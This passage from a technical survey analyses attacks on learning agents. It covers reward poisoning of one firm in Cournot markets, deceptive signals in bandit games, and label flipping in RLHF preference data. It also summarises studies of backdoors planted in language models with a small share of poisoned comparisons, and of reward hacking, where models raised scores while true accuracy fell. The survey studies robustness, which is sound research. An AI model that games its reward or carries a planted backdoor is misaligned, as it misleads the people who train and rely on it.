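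There is also a good case for calling the designer's intervention a use of convergence. The designer can predict the outcome only because no-regret agents reliably approach the CCE of the game they observe. Convergence in the true game would have given each agent 0.2 instead of 0.6. A legislator who taxes pollution relies on the same mechanism, and few people would say that firms responding to the tax have failed to learn.

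The correct reading depends on what an agent would receive if it deviated. If the designer would collect a tax of 0.4 from a lone defector, the defector would keep 0.4, and cooperation is a true best response. The altered table is then the true game, and its CCE gap is zero. If the designer changes only the score that the agent learns from, and the agent's owner would still receive 0.8, the true CCE gap is 0.2. The agents would play identically in both cases, so their behaviour does not show which reading is correct. This ambiguity does not arise in steering with vanishing payments, because the target is an equilibrium with or without the payments.

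The distinction also matters for defence. Suppose both agents run an algorithm that withstands a known corruption budget, and the designer stays within it. If the budget is a small enough share of T, the agents approach mutual defection, the CCE of the original prisoner's dilemma. The algorithm that would protect one agent from exploitation therefore also prevents a benevolent designer from tripling both agents' rewards.

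## A single agent with a corrupted reward in a market

An adversary who can alter only one agent's rewards may still move all the others, because they respond to what that agent does. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* for a class of games with continuous actions, such as markets in which firms choose how much to produce. Without interference, play in these games settles at a unique Nash equilibrium. The adversary can make all the firms settle somewhere else by falsifying one firm's profit figures, with a total change that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

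### Competition in quantities

In the model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, n firms sell the same product. Firm i produces xᵢ units at a cost of c each, and the price falls as total output X rises. If the price is linear, the firm's profit is

xᵢ(a − bX) − cxᵢ.

*No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games* (Shi and Zhang, 2019) gives the example of wholesale electricity, where generators decide how much to supply and the total supply sets the price.

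Yao and colleagues' simulations use a = 10, b = 0.05 and c = 1. A firm's best response is then (180 − the others' total output)/2. With ten firms, the equilibrium price is 1.82, and each firm produces 16.4 units and earns 13.4 per round.

The result depends on a property called strong monotonicity. Let gᵢ(x) be firm i's marginal profit, the extra profit per additional unit, when the firms' outputs are x. A game is β-strongly monotone if any two lists of outputs x and x′ satisfy

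Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)(gᵢ(x′) − gᵢ(x)) ≤ −β Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)².

Roughly, when firms expand, their marginal profits must fall at least in proportion. In the linear Cournot game, gᵢ = a − c − bX − bxᵢ and the left side equals −b(X′ − X)² − b Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², so the condition holds with β = b. The condition also rules out a second equilibrium. If every firm produces a positive amount below its capacity in equilibrium, all marginal profits are zero there. Two such equilibria would violate the condition, because the left side would be zero and the right side negative.

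The condition can fail if the price is not linear, as in Shi and Zhang's example with four firms, where the price cannot fall below zero.

### How the firms learn

A firm that sees only its own profit can estimate its marginal profit by experimenting. Suppose it plans to produce x units, tosses a coin, and produces x + h after heads and x − h after tails. It then divides its profit by h, and reverses the sign if the coin showed tails. On average this gives

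[profit(x + h) − profit(x − h)]/(2h),

the slope of the profit curve around x. The firm moves its plan a little in the direction of the estimate and repeats.

*Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the fastest known method of this kind. If every player uses it, the expected squared distance from equilibrium falls as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate was T^(−1/3), and no method with bandit feedback can improve on 1/√T. Each player's regret is of order √T.

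Low regret alone does not guarantee that play converges. Suppose two of the ten firms swap roles each round, one producing 5 units more than its equilibrium output and the other 5 less, while the remaining eight produce their equilibrium output. Total output and the price never change, so each firm still earns 13.4 on average, and no fixed output would have earned more. No firm has any regret, yet play never converges. This example contradicts Shi and Zhang's statement that play converges to the Nash equilibrium under every no-regret rule. Yao and colleagues assume that play itself converges, which is a stronger condition than vanishing regret.

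### One firm with altered profits

For any given output of the other firms, the victim's true profit curve peaks at its best response. The adversary shifts this curve to the right by an amount s of its choosing, then lowers it until its peak lies on the original curve. The victim's observed best response is then s units above its true one, and its observed and true profits are equal at that output.

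In the linear Cournot game, the difference between observed and true profit works out to

2bs · (victim's output − target), where target = true best response + s.

If s = 10, then 2bs = 1. The adversary adds 1 to the victim's reward for every unit the victim produces and subtracts the target output, so the victim learns as if production were free.

Suppose all ten firms start at 16.4 units and the victim's target is 26.4. The victim observes a profit of 3.4 at its current output and would observe 8.4 if it produced 26.4, so it expands. This lowers the price, and the other firms cut back. Their cuts raise the victim's best response and, with it, the target. The firms settle at the Nash equilibrium of the observed game.

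| | True equilibrium | Shifted equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's output | 16.4 | 34.5 |
| Output of each other firm | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Price | 1.82 | 1.73 |
| Victim's true profit | 13.4 | 25.1 |
| Profit of each other firm | 13.4 | 10.6 |
| Total true profit | 134 | 120 |

The other nine firms see correct profits throughout. They respond sensibly to a competitor that produces too much.

The shifted point is not a Nash equilibrium of the true game, because with the others' output fixed, the victim could cut its own from 34.5 to 24.5 and earn 30.1 instead of 25.1. Constant play at this point is therefore not a CCE of the true game. The CCE gap in the true game approaches 5 per round (bs² in general), while the gap in the observed game goes to zero.

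The victim still earns almost twice as much as before the attack. Its overproduction has led its competitors to produce less, and regret does not measure this benefit because it is calculated with their output held fixed. A downward shift has the opposite effect. With s = −5, the victim ends up producing 7.3 units and earning 6.3, less than half of its original profit.

### Why the attack gets cheaper

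The adversary's cost in each round is proportional to the distance between the victim's output and its target. This distance may be large early on, but it shrinks as the firms approach the shifted equilibrium, so the adversary makes smaller and smaller changes.

The average corruption per round goes to zero if only changes to the played action's reward are counted, but not if changes to every action's reward are counted. The same is true when a designer alters every agent's payoffs. At the shifted equilibrium, the adversary would still understate the profit from producing nothing by 34.5. An adversary who could only raise profits would have to add at least 5 per round on average to keep the victim there.

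Yao and colleagues' main theorem covers any strongly monotone game and any learning dynamics that converge at a known rate. If the expected squared distance from equilibrium falls like t^(−2α), the expected total cost of the attack is at most of order

T^(1 − 2α/3).

At the fastest rate, α = 1/4, this is T^(5/6), or about 100,000 over a million rounds if we ignore constants. So the adversary changes the victim's reward by about 0.1 per round on average, and this average falls as T grows.

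The shift must be small enough to keep the altered game strongly monotone, or the dynamics might not converge. A linear Cournot game allows a shift of any size, because sliding the victim's profit curve sideways doesn't change its curvature. In a Tullock contest, where participants spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize, the largest shift the guarantee covers shrinks as the number of participants grows. The target must also be an output that the victim can choose. If the target is below zero, the victim stops at zero and the adversary has to keep corrupting the reward.

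### Speed against robustness

Fast convergence helps the adversary because the victim reaches the adversary's target sooner. Yao and colleagues test whether slower learning offers protection by analysing Lin and colleagues' algorithm with a learning rate that falls like t^(−φ). They let the adversary alter the rewards of any number of agents.

Suppose the total corruption up to each round t is at most of order t^ρ. Then the expected squared distance from the true equilibrium after T rounds is at most of the order of the largest of T^(φ−1), T^(−φ) and T^(ρ − (φ+1)/2). The last term comes from the corruption and goes to zero as T grows if ρ is below (φ + 1)/2. A faster decline in the learning rate raises this limit, because each false reward then moves the agent's plan less. The table gives the orders of magnitude for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

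| Learning rate | Squared distance without an attack | Budget the algorithm withstands | Budget sufficient for the attack (main theorem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−0.5) | 0.001 | below T^0.75 (32,000) | T^0.83 (100,000) |
| t^(−0.7) | 0.016 | below T^0.85 (126,000) | T^0.90 (251,000) |
| t^(−0.9) | 0.25 | below T^0.95 (501,000) | T^0.97 (631,000) |

At the fastest rate, some dynamics withstand every budget below T^0.75, and all dynamics fail above about T^0.83. Yao and colleagues leave open what happens between these two budgets. They ask whether an attack can succeed with a smaller budget, whether a more robust algorithm exists, and whether an adversary gains anything by seeing the algorithm before choosing the attack.

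A tighter calculation of the attack's cost appears to close the band. Their proof separates the rounds in which play is close to the shifted equilibrium from the unlikely ones in which it is not, and assigns the largest possible cost to the latter. But under their assumptions, the cost is at most a constant times the distance from the shifted equilibrium. The expected distance is at most the square root of the expected squared distance, so the expected cost in round t is at most of order t^(−α). Summing over T rounds gives at most order T^(1−α), or T^0.75 at the fastest rate. Up to constants and logarithms, this matches the budget that Lin and colleagues' algorithm withstands, at the slower rates too.

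Against a budget of T^0.9, even the best learning rate makes the squared distance fall only like T^(−0.067), which is still about 0.4 after a million rounds. As with finitely many actions, choosing the learning rate to protect against corruption slows convergence even if nobody attacks.

Slow convergence does not by itself protect an algorithm from corruption. For an older algorithm whose squared distance falls like T^(−1/3), Yao and colleagues can prove resistance only to corruption budgets below T^0.67, and slowing the algorithm further does not improve that guarantee.

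An adversary who only wants to delay learning needs a much smaller budget. By attacking during the first √T rounds and then stopping, it can add cumulative squared error of order √T, which is as much as the fastest dynamics accumulate without an attack. By the main theorem, this takes a budget of about T^0.42, or roughly 300 over a million rounds. Budgets below T^0.25, or about 30 over the same period, do not affect the convergence rate of Lin and colleagues' algorithm.

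### The Cournot experiment

Yao and colleagues simulated markets of 10, 50 and 100 firms that could each produce between 0 and 50 units. All the firms ran Lin and colleagues' algorithm with one of the three learning rates in the table, and the adversary attacked firm 1 with a shift of 10 units. They repeated each simulation 20 times, with fewer than 20,000 rounds per run.

Without an attack, play approached the true equilibrium, and it did so fastest when the learning rate fell most slowly. Under attack, the distance from the true equilibrium stopped shrinking in markets of all three sizes. In the ten-firm market, the adversary's cumulative cost grew more slowly than the number of rounds and was lowest against the fastest learners. The same patterns appeared in a second set of markets, where firms had different costs and the shift was 15.

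The results on group size are harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues report that the displacement shrank as the number of firms grew. This is consistent with their theorem, which guarantees a displacement of at least |s|/(n + 1) in this game. But that is only a lower bound, and in the exact solution of the linear game the displacement grows slightly with the number of firms. The victim's output changes by 2sn/(n + 1), and each other firm's output changes by 2s/(n + 1) in the opposite direction. For an upward shift of 10, the total distance between the two equilibria is 19.0 with 10 firms, 19.8 with 50 and 19.9 with 100. Each of the other firms loses a ninth of its output in all three markets.

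A downward shift does produce a smaller displacement as the number of firms grows, because the victim cannot produce less than zero. Its equilibrium output is 16.4 units with 10 firms, 3.5 with 50 and 1.8 with 100, so the largest possible displacement falls from 17.1 to 3.6 and then 1.8. The paper's main text describes a downward shift and its appendix an upward one, and both report that the displacement declined. In the upward case, the decline may have appeared because the firms had not finished learning. With the older algorithm, Yao and colleagues found no clear effect of the number of firms.

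The appendix also reports that social welfare fell under the upward shift. This agrees with the calculation above, in which total profit falls from 134 to 120.

### Moving the equilibrium without altering a reward

A competitor may be able to mislead a firm without altering its profit figures. The slope estimate works only if the other firms' choices are independent of the firm's coin toss. Suppose a rival finds out how the coin landed and raises its own output slightly whenever the firm tests a higher output. The price then falls more than it would from the firm's increase alone, so the firm underestimates its marginal profit and produces less.

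*The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) analyses this kind of deception in strongly monotone two-player games. The deceiver needs only a noisy signal correlated with the victim's experiments. The error the deceiver causes in the victim's slope estimate is proportional to how strongly it reacts, how informative the signal is, and how much its action affects the victim's payoff. Making the experiments smaller does not remove this error. If the deceiver's reaction is not too strong, play converges to a small neighbourhood of a shifted equilibrium.

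In the simulation, two players divided their demand between two shared resources, and the deceiver received a signal in 75% of rounds. At the shifted equilibrium, the victim's demand for both resources was 28% lower, and the deceiver's cost per round was 1.15 lower.

All observed rewards are true rewards here, so the corruption budget is zero under either count. The true CCE gap is still positive because the victim could gain by changing its action alone. The usual guarantees assume that the others act without knowing the victim's current draw, so they do not apply. As a simple defence, the victim can draw its experiment again after the leak, or privately reverse its direction half of the time. Both methods brought play back to the original equilibrium in the simulations.

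### Unknown payoffs and multiple equilibria

Yao and colleagues' adversary must know the victim's payoff function and see the other agents' actions to calculate the victim's best response. Yao and colleagues leave open whether an adversary could instead learn what it needs by watching play.

Knowing the payoffs may matter less than it seems when firms learn from slope estimates. The adversary could add 1 to the victim's profit for every unit it produces and subtract the victim's output in the previous round. The subtracted amount is fixed before the coin toss, so it cancels out of the slope estimate on average, and the victim still learns as if production were free. Once the victim's output settles, the two changes almost cancel, so the adversary barely alters the reward. The adversary can use this method to push the victim's output up or down, but it cannot predict where the market will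 settle without knowing the payoffs. The argument does not extend to every learning rule, because the observed rewards now depend on past play and no longer form a fixed game.

In games with finitely many actions, an outsider can learn an agent's payoffs by paying it. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the outsider repeatedly lowers the payment for actions the agent has just played, relative to the others. The average payments approach the point where all actions are equally attractive, so the outsider can infer the differences in payoff from the differences in average payment. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies an outsider who cannot pay and can influence a learner only through its own moves in the game. Zhang and colleagues cite it for strong impossibility results, which show that such an outsider cannot learn the payoffs without further assumptions or knowledge of the learner's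 algorithm.

Yao and colleagues' theorem does not cover games with many equilibria, because it needs dynamics that converge to a unique Nash equilibrium both with and without the attack. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) points out that in general games, no dynamics can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium if each player's rule ignores the others' payoffs. Vanishing regret still brings average play to the set of CCE of the observed game, but Yao and colleagues' theorem does not predict where in that set it will end up.

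With finitely many actions, an adversary can still keep one no-regret agent on a chosen action with an average corruption per round that tends to zero. But if there are several other players, the game among them may have many coarse correlated equilibria, and controlling that agent does not determine which of these the others will approach.

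## Rewards learned from partly corrupted human preferences

Developers often cannot write down the reward they want an AI agent to pursue, so they estimate it from people's choices between outputs. An adversary who tampers with those choices corrupts the estimate before the agent starts playing.

### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better output from each pair they are shown. Developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to these comparisons. The agent then trains on the model's scores, receiving one number per output with no information about where it came from.

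Fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers output x to output y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The fitted scores r are those that make the recorded choices most likely. This likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so a constant added to all of them cannot be determined from comparisons. This is harmless because the constant leaves every regret unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about systems that pick the highest-scoring of several outputs.

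Suppose raters compare outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma from one agent's point of view. Against a defector, defection earns 0.2 and cooperation earns 0, so raters prefer defection with probability σ(0.2), or about 55%. An adversary who changes 5% of the labels for this comparison lowers that share to 50%, making the two actions look equally good. Changing 10% reverses the difference, so that cooperation appears better by 0.2. If this comparison makes up a tenth of the dataset, the reversal requires changing only 1% of all labels.

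The attack requires changing few labels because the raters already disagree often. If the rewards differed by 4, raters would choose the better outcome 98% of the time, and the adversary would have to change 48% of the labels to hide the difference.

### Where an adversary can enter

An adversary with access to the stored comparisons can flip labels or insert invented comparisons. Dishonest raters can do much the same without that access. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare language models. In one study, a few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million changed the top of the ranking. In another, attackers could tell which model had written an answer, which let them systematically vote for or against it.

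If developers finish fitting the reward model before the agent starts, tampering with the comparisons produces a fixed wrong reward. Average play then approaches the set of CCE of the game with those wrong payoffs, as it does when a designer alters every agent's payoffs.

An adversary who tampers with the scoring at run time can change the reward each round, possibly after seeing the agent's action. Corruption also varies over time if raters keep supplying comparisons while the agent learns.

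A fixed error in the learned rewards can leave a true CCE gap of up to twice its size, so the main question for stored data is how large an error a small share of bad comparisons can cause.

### Several agents and one dataset

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study this question in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* for n agents in a Markov game that lasts H steps. At each step, all agents see the current state and act simultaneously, and their joint action determines their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A trajectory is the record of one complete play of the game.

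The dataset contains m pairs of trajectories. Each pair has n labels, one per agent, showing which trajectory is better for that agent. An attacker who sees the whole dataset can replace up to a fraction e of the entries with anything, including invented trajectories. The learner knows e but never interacts with the game, so it must find a joint policy, a rule for how all the agents act in each state, from the dataset alone.

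Rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features of the state and the joint action. The prisoner's dilemma has a single step, and its features can mark which of the four joint actions occurred, so d is 4. Nika and colleagues define the Nash gap of a policy as the sum, rather than the maximum, of what each agent could gain in true reward by deviating alone. For policies that correlate the agents' actions, the corresponding sum is the CCE gap.

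### What the data must cover

Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma have always acted alike, so the data contain only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The comparisons show that mutual cooperation is worth 0.4 more to each agent. But a second game, in which both agents earn 0.4 when they choose differently, would produce the same comparisons. In that game, cooperation earns 0.2 more than defection whatever the other agent does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

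The data therefore cover the equilibrium of both games, but nobody can tell from them which game the agents are playing. An agent that cooperates with probability x could gain 0.2x by always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, and 0.2(1 − x) by always cooperating in the second game. Whatever x is, at least one of these gains is 0.1 or more, even with infinite, uncorrupted data.

A single agent does not have this problem. If the data cover its best action, it can assume the worst about all other actions and avoid them without losing reward. In a game, showing that no player would gain by deviating requires knowing what deviations would earn.

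Unilateral coverage means that the data cover an equilibrium and every deviation from it by one player. In the prisoner's dilemma, this requires data on mutual defection and on both outcomes in which exactly one agent cooperates, but not on mutual cooperation. Uniform coverage requires data on every direction of the feature space, which here means all four joint actions. The difference grows quickly with the number of agents. With five agents and ten actions each, a pure equilibrium and its single-player deviations make up 46 of the 100,000 joint actions.

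In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that when preferences are uncorrupted, unilateral coverage is enough but covering the equilibrium alone is not. They also trained agents on simulated preferences in Overcooked, a game in which two agents must coordinate in a small kitchen. The datasets were the same size but mixed different kinds of play.

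| Recorded play | Average return |
|---|---|
| Experts only | 3 |
| Three quarters experts, one quarter random play | 35 |
| Half experts, one quarter an expert with a weaker partner, one quarter random play | 222 |
| Equal parts of experts, weaker agents, mixed pairs and random play | 239 |

Replacing expert play with mixed pairs (single-player deviations) in a quarter of the dataset raised the return from 35 to 222. The benefit depends on the game. In a simple task where agents spread out over several landmarks, all four datasets gave similar results. In a pursuit game that required precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

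### How the gap depends on the corrupted share

Under uniform coverage, Nika and colleagues proceed in three steps.

1. Estimate each agent's reward with a trimmed fit, which leaves out the comparisons that agree least with the rest.
2. For every joint policy, work backwards from the last step to estimate what each agent would earn. Use the highest plausible rewards for deviating and the lowest plausible rewards for following the policy.
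3. Choose the policy with the smallest estimated gap.

With high probability, the estimated gap is at least as large as the true gap. The resulting Nash gap is of order n·e^(1−o(1)) + n/√m, where the o(1) term goes to zero as e does. The gap is therefore nearly proportional to the corrupted share, and no method can do better than linear.

However, this short form leaves out a factor of exp(H + √log(n/(2δe))), where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For two agents, one step and e = δ = 0.01, the factor is about 57. Multiplying it by n and e gives a gap of 1.1, even before accounting for imperfect coverage. A guarantee that loose is of little use when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With ten steps instead of one, the factor is about 460,000.

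Unilateral coverage makes the problem harder because many reward functions may fit the data almost equally well but assign different rewards to joint actions the data do not cover. Nika and colleagues therefore search for the worst plausible reward function. They start from a plausible one and adjust it for T₁ steps in the direction that increases the Nash gap of the covered equilibrium. They do not know this equilibrium, so they estimate the direction from the average difference in features between two groups of recorded trajectories. The estimate is biased but accurate enough for the proof. They then choose the policy with the smallest estimated gap under the resulting reward function, with an extra allowance for poorly covered actions.

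This gives a Nash gap of order n√e + n/√m + n/√T₁, if we leave out the dependence on H, d and coverage. Reducing the corrupted share e from 1% to 0.01% reduces the first term by a factor of 10, whereas a term linear in e would fall by a factor of 100. The best bounds for a single agent under similar coverage also have √e. The known lower bounds are linear in e, so Nika and colleagues leave open whether √e is optimal.

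In the prisoner's dilemma, if mutual defection and its two single-player deviations each make up a third of the data, the first term contributes about 10√e to the full bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. At e = 1%, this equals the whole range of the rewards. It falls to 0.1 only if the attacker controls no more than one entry in 10,000.

### Why a CCE is easier to compute

Both algorithms examine every joint policy, which is impractical in all but the smallest games. A Nash equilibrium would be hard to find even with known rewards, because the players must randomise independently and the equilibrium conditions therefore contain products of their unknown probabilities. A CCE can be any distribution over joint actions, and its conditions are linear in the probabilities of those actions. No-regret learners can also find one by playing against each other.

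Nika and colleagues use this in a third algorithm, which again needs only unilateral coverage. The algorithm estimates rewards as before, then treats each state at the last step as a separate one-shot game. Simulated players run Optimistic Hedge, an optimistic version of exponential weights, for T₂ rounds, and their average play becomes the policy for that state. The algorithm then moves one step back, adds the estimated value of what follows to the rewards, and repeats the simulation. Simulating the players can guarantee the conditions that optimistic methods need for fast convergence.

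The true CCE gap is again of order n√e + n/√m + n/√T₁, plus a term of order Hn²/T₂ from the simulation. Running the simulation longer shrinks this last term but does not correct errors in the learned rewards.

The running time is of order (nd)^(log(1/e)) plus a polynomial. It is quasi-polynomial because the exponent is not fixed but grows logarithmically in 1/e. For two agents (n = 2), 100 features (d = 100) and e = 1%, the first term is about 40 billion operations, ignoring constants. Nika and colleagues have not yet tested any of the three algorithms in experiments.

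### A gap that more data cannot close

In repeated play, agents keep receiving new rewards, and their true CCE gap goes to zero if the corruption budget grows slowly enough. Here the attacker corrupts a constant share of the data, so the number of corrupted entries grows with the dataset. As m grows, the n/√m term goes to zero, but the term with √e remains.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* why no algorithm can avoid such a loss. They consider a single agent learning from recorded rewards. With d actions, at least one action accounts for no more than 1/d of the data. An attacker who controls a share e of all entries can corrupt a share of up to d·e of that action's entries. If e is 1% and there are 20 actions, this is a fifth of the data on the rarest action. The learner cannot tell whether the action is good or the attacker has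 made it look good, and either guess may be wrong. Over H steps, the unavoidable loss is of order dHe, even with infinite data. More data reduce this loss only if they are cleaner or cover the rare actions better.

The same paper proves that without full coverage, no algorithm can adapt to an unknown e. The learner therefore needs an outside estimate of how much of its data an attacker could have changed, just as it needs an outside bound on a strong adversary's budget.

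Agents could instead run ordinary no-regret learning on the fitted reward model's scores. In a one-step game with uniform coverage, the trimmed fit bounds the error in every reward, so the true CCE gap in the limit is at most twice the largest error. Unilateral coverage gives no such bound. If the data on the prisoner's dilemma do not include mutual cooperation, the reward model might score it at 0.9 instead of 0.6. Mutual cooperation would then be an equilibrium of the observed game, and agents could settle there with a true gap of 0.2.

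### Comparisons collected during learning

Raters may also supply comparisons while the learner is choosing what to show them. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that presents two options from a continuous d-dimensional set in each round. The user prefers option a to option b with probability σ(μ(a) − μ(b) + cₜ), where μ is the user's true utility and cₜ is the corruption. An adversary may choose cₜ after seeing both options, but |cₜ| is at most of order t^(ρ−1), so the total corruption over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ. The shrinking limit represents users who gradually get better at judging what they want.

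No learner can guarantee regret below the order of

d · max(√T, T^ρ),

even if it knows ρ. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm matches this up to logarithms by learning more slowly when ρ is large. Ignoring constants and d, a million rounds with ρ = 0.5 give a regret of 1,000, the same as without corruption. With ρ = 0.75, regret rises to 32,000. At ρ = 1, the error no longer shrinks and regret can grow in proportion to T, much as a constant share of bad data leaves a permanent gap.

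A learner that does not know ρ must trade off speed against robustness. A learning rate that gives regret of order √T without corruption tolerates total corruption below T^0.75, the same threshold as for the fastest learners in Cournot markets.

An adversary that flips comparison outcomes has more power than one that slightly shifts the user's utility. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) proves that C corrupted comparisons can force regret of order dC, in addition to the usual d√T. The adversary hides the value of one option until its budget runs out, as in the lower bound for a strong adversary and K actions. Both papers study one learner and one user with fixed tastes, so neither bound applies to a game.

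### Tampering with real preference data

*SAFER* (2025), a study of safety in reward models, reports two earlier findings that small changes to the data can have large effects on language models. In one, attackers planted a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, by inserting 0.5% poisoned comparisons. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the other, attackers manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels.

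Clean data rarely contain the trigger, so they provide poor coverage of inputs where it appears. Corrupted examples can therefore be most of the evidence about how to behave on those inputs, even when they are a small share of the whole dataset. A bound that depends on e but assumes good coverage does not apply to those inputs.

The attacker's type of access also matters. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that attackers who can only add comparisons may need to add many, while those who can choose which existing labels to flip may need to flip only a few. Nika and colleagues' attacker can choose which labels to flip because it sees the whole dataset before changing anything.

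Huang and colleagues measured how much fitted Bradley–Terry scores depend on individual votes. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) from a Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to change the top-ranked model. In both votes, a leading model had lost to a much weaker one. On MT-bench, which uses carefully designed questions and expert raters, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the top-ranked model.

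Such fragility need not produce a large CCE gap. The two leading models on Chatbot Arena had almost equal scores, and an agent that confuses two such actions loses little reward. The theorems bound this loss but do not guarantee that the learner ranks every action correctly.

### Errors that training finds by itself

A reward model can also be badly wrong without an attacker. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" to mean training that shifts an agent towards outputs with high scores but lower true quality.

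*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on an imperfect reward for legal reasoning. The observed reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model's answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The correlation between observed and true reward stayed near zero throughout training. The inequality for bounded errors still holds in such a case, but with errors this large it guarantees almost nothing.

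Testing a reward model before training may not reveal the problem. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model with each of two reward models that had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. The observed reward rose steadily both times. With one reward model, the language model kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, but with the other its performance collapsed. Benchmark accuracy averages over a fixed set of outputs, whereas the all-action count uses the largest error on any action available to the agent. Training moves the agent towards outputs that the reward model overrates, which may be rare in the benchmark.

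Training a reward model on more comparisons improves the answers it chooses, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then let each small model choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to a question and measured the true reward of its choice. As the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward the small models reached grew roughly like √(log M), though for the smallest model, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost equally well.

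A simple calculation explains the slow growth. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs. If the rewards of different outputs are independent, the learner knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of 2M random draws. If rewards also follow a normal distribution, the best draw is at most about √(2 ln(2M)) standard deviations above the average, or 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. The gain also cannot exceed √(2K) standard deviations, where K measures how far training moves the agent from its original behaviour (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow only in proportion to log M, since further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

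A language model can produce far more outputs than people can compare, so preference data cannot cover individual outputs uniformly. Uniform coverage becomes plausible only if a modest number of features captures everything that matters about an output, as the linear model of Nika and colleagues assumes.

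## Opponents who respond to the agent's past play

External regret can be a poor measure of an agent's performance even when the agent sees its true rewards, because it doesn't account for how opponents would have reacted to different play. The CCE theorem still holds, but a CCE gap of zero means only that no player could have gained by switching to a single fixed action if the others' play had stayed the same.

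### Tit-for-tat and external regret

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such players always cooperate and earn 0.6 each per round. Either would have earned 0.8 per round by always defecting if the other had kept cooperating regardless. Each therefore has an external regret of 0.2T over T rounds, and the CCE gap is 0.2. Two no-regret learners have no such gap, but they end up with 0.2 each per round.

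In this game, an agent's reward is 0.2, plus 0.6 if the other agent cooperates, minus 0.2 if the agent itself cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.2 now and raises it by 0.6 in the next round. External regret counts only the immediate loss. Over a million rounds, an Exp3 agent facing tit-for-tat cooperates at most 8,325 times on average, so it earns at most about 0.203 per round, compared with 0.6 per round for always cooperating.

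### Policy regret

Policy regret includes the opponents' reactions. Write uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the agent's reward in round t when its actions so far were a₁ to aₜ. The earlier actions matter because the opponents may have responded to them. Policy regret is then

P(T) = max over b of Σₜ uₜ(b, …, b) − E Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

The Exp3 agent above has a policy regret of at least 396,000 over a million rounds. Two tit-for-tat players have no policy regret, since always defecting would have earned either of them 0.8 in the first round and only 0.2 in each later round.

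Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari named this quantity policy regret in 2012 and showed how to keep it low against an opponent who reacts only to the agent's last m actions. The agent holds each action for a block of more than m rounds and runs an ordinary no-regret learner on the blocks. This slows learning. With bandit feedback, the lowest achievable policy regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is on the order of 10,000, compared with 1,000 for external regret.

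### When the two kinds of regret conflict

An agent can have low policy regret and high external regret, so policy regret is not the stricter standard. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs rewards for which no agent can keep both low. In the simplest case, an agent chooses between A and B. After two consecutive As, choosing A again gives a reward of 0.5 and choosing B gives 1. In all other rounds, both actions give 0.

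Always playing A earns 0.5 per round, which is the benchmark for policy regret. Each B reduces the reward to zero for at least the next two rounds, so an agent can match the benchmark only by playing A in almost every round. Such an agent has external regret of about 0.5 per round, because playing B after two As would have earned 1, and external regret takes the two As as given.

An agent without external regret must play B almost every time B would pay 1. That opportunity then comes at most once in three rounds, so the agent earns at most 1/3 per round and has a policy regret of at least 1/6. Repeating A, A, B achieves exactly this. (The paper's proof says that such an agent earns almost nothing, which this cycle contradicts, but the theorem still holds.)

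An opponent who pursues its own interests would have little reason to produce such rewards. Arora and colleagues show that the conflict disappears in two-player games if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, meaning that each algorithm's probabilities change little when the other player's last m actions change. For Exp3 and exponential weights, the effect adds up to at most order m√T over the whole game. Policy regret is at most external regret plus the change in reward due to the opponent's reaction, so it is also at most of order m√T.

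The result depends on such opponents reacting slowly, and it accounts only for their reactions to the agent's last m actions, where m is much smaller than √T. Over a million rounds, ten rounds of different play shift an Exp3 opponent's probabilities by about 1%. A deviation lasting half the game could shift them completely, but the bound does not measure what an agent could gain from such a deviation.

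### Policy equilibria

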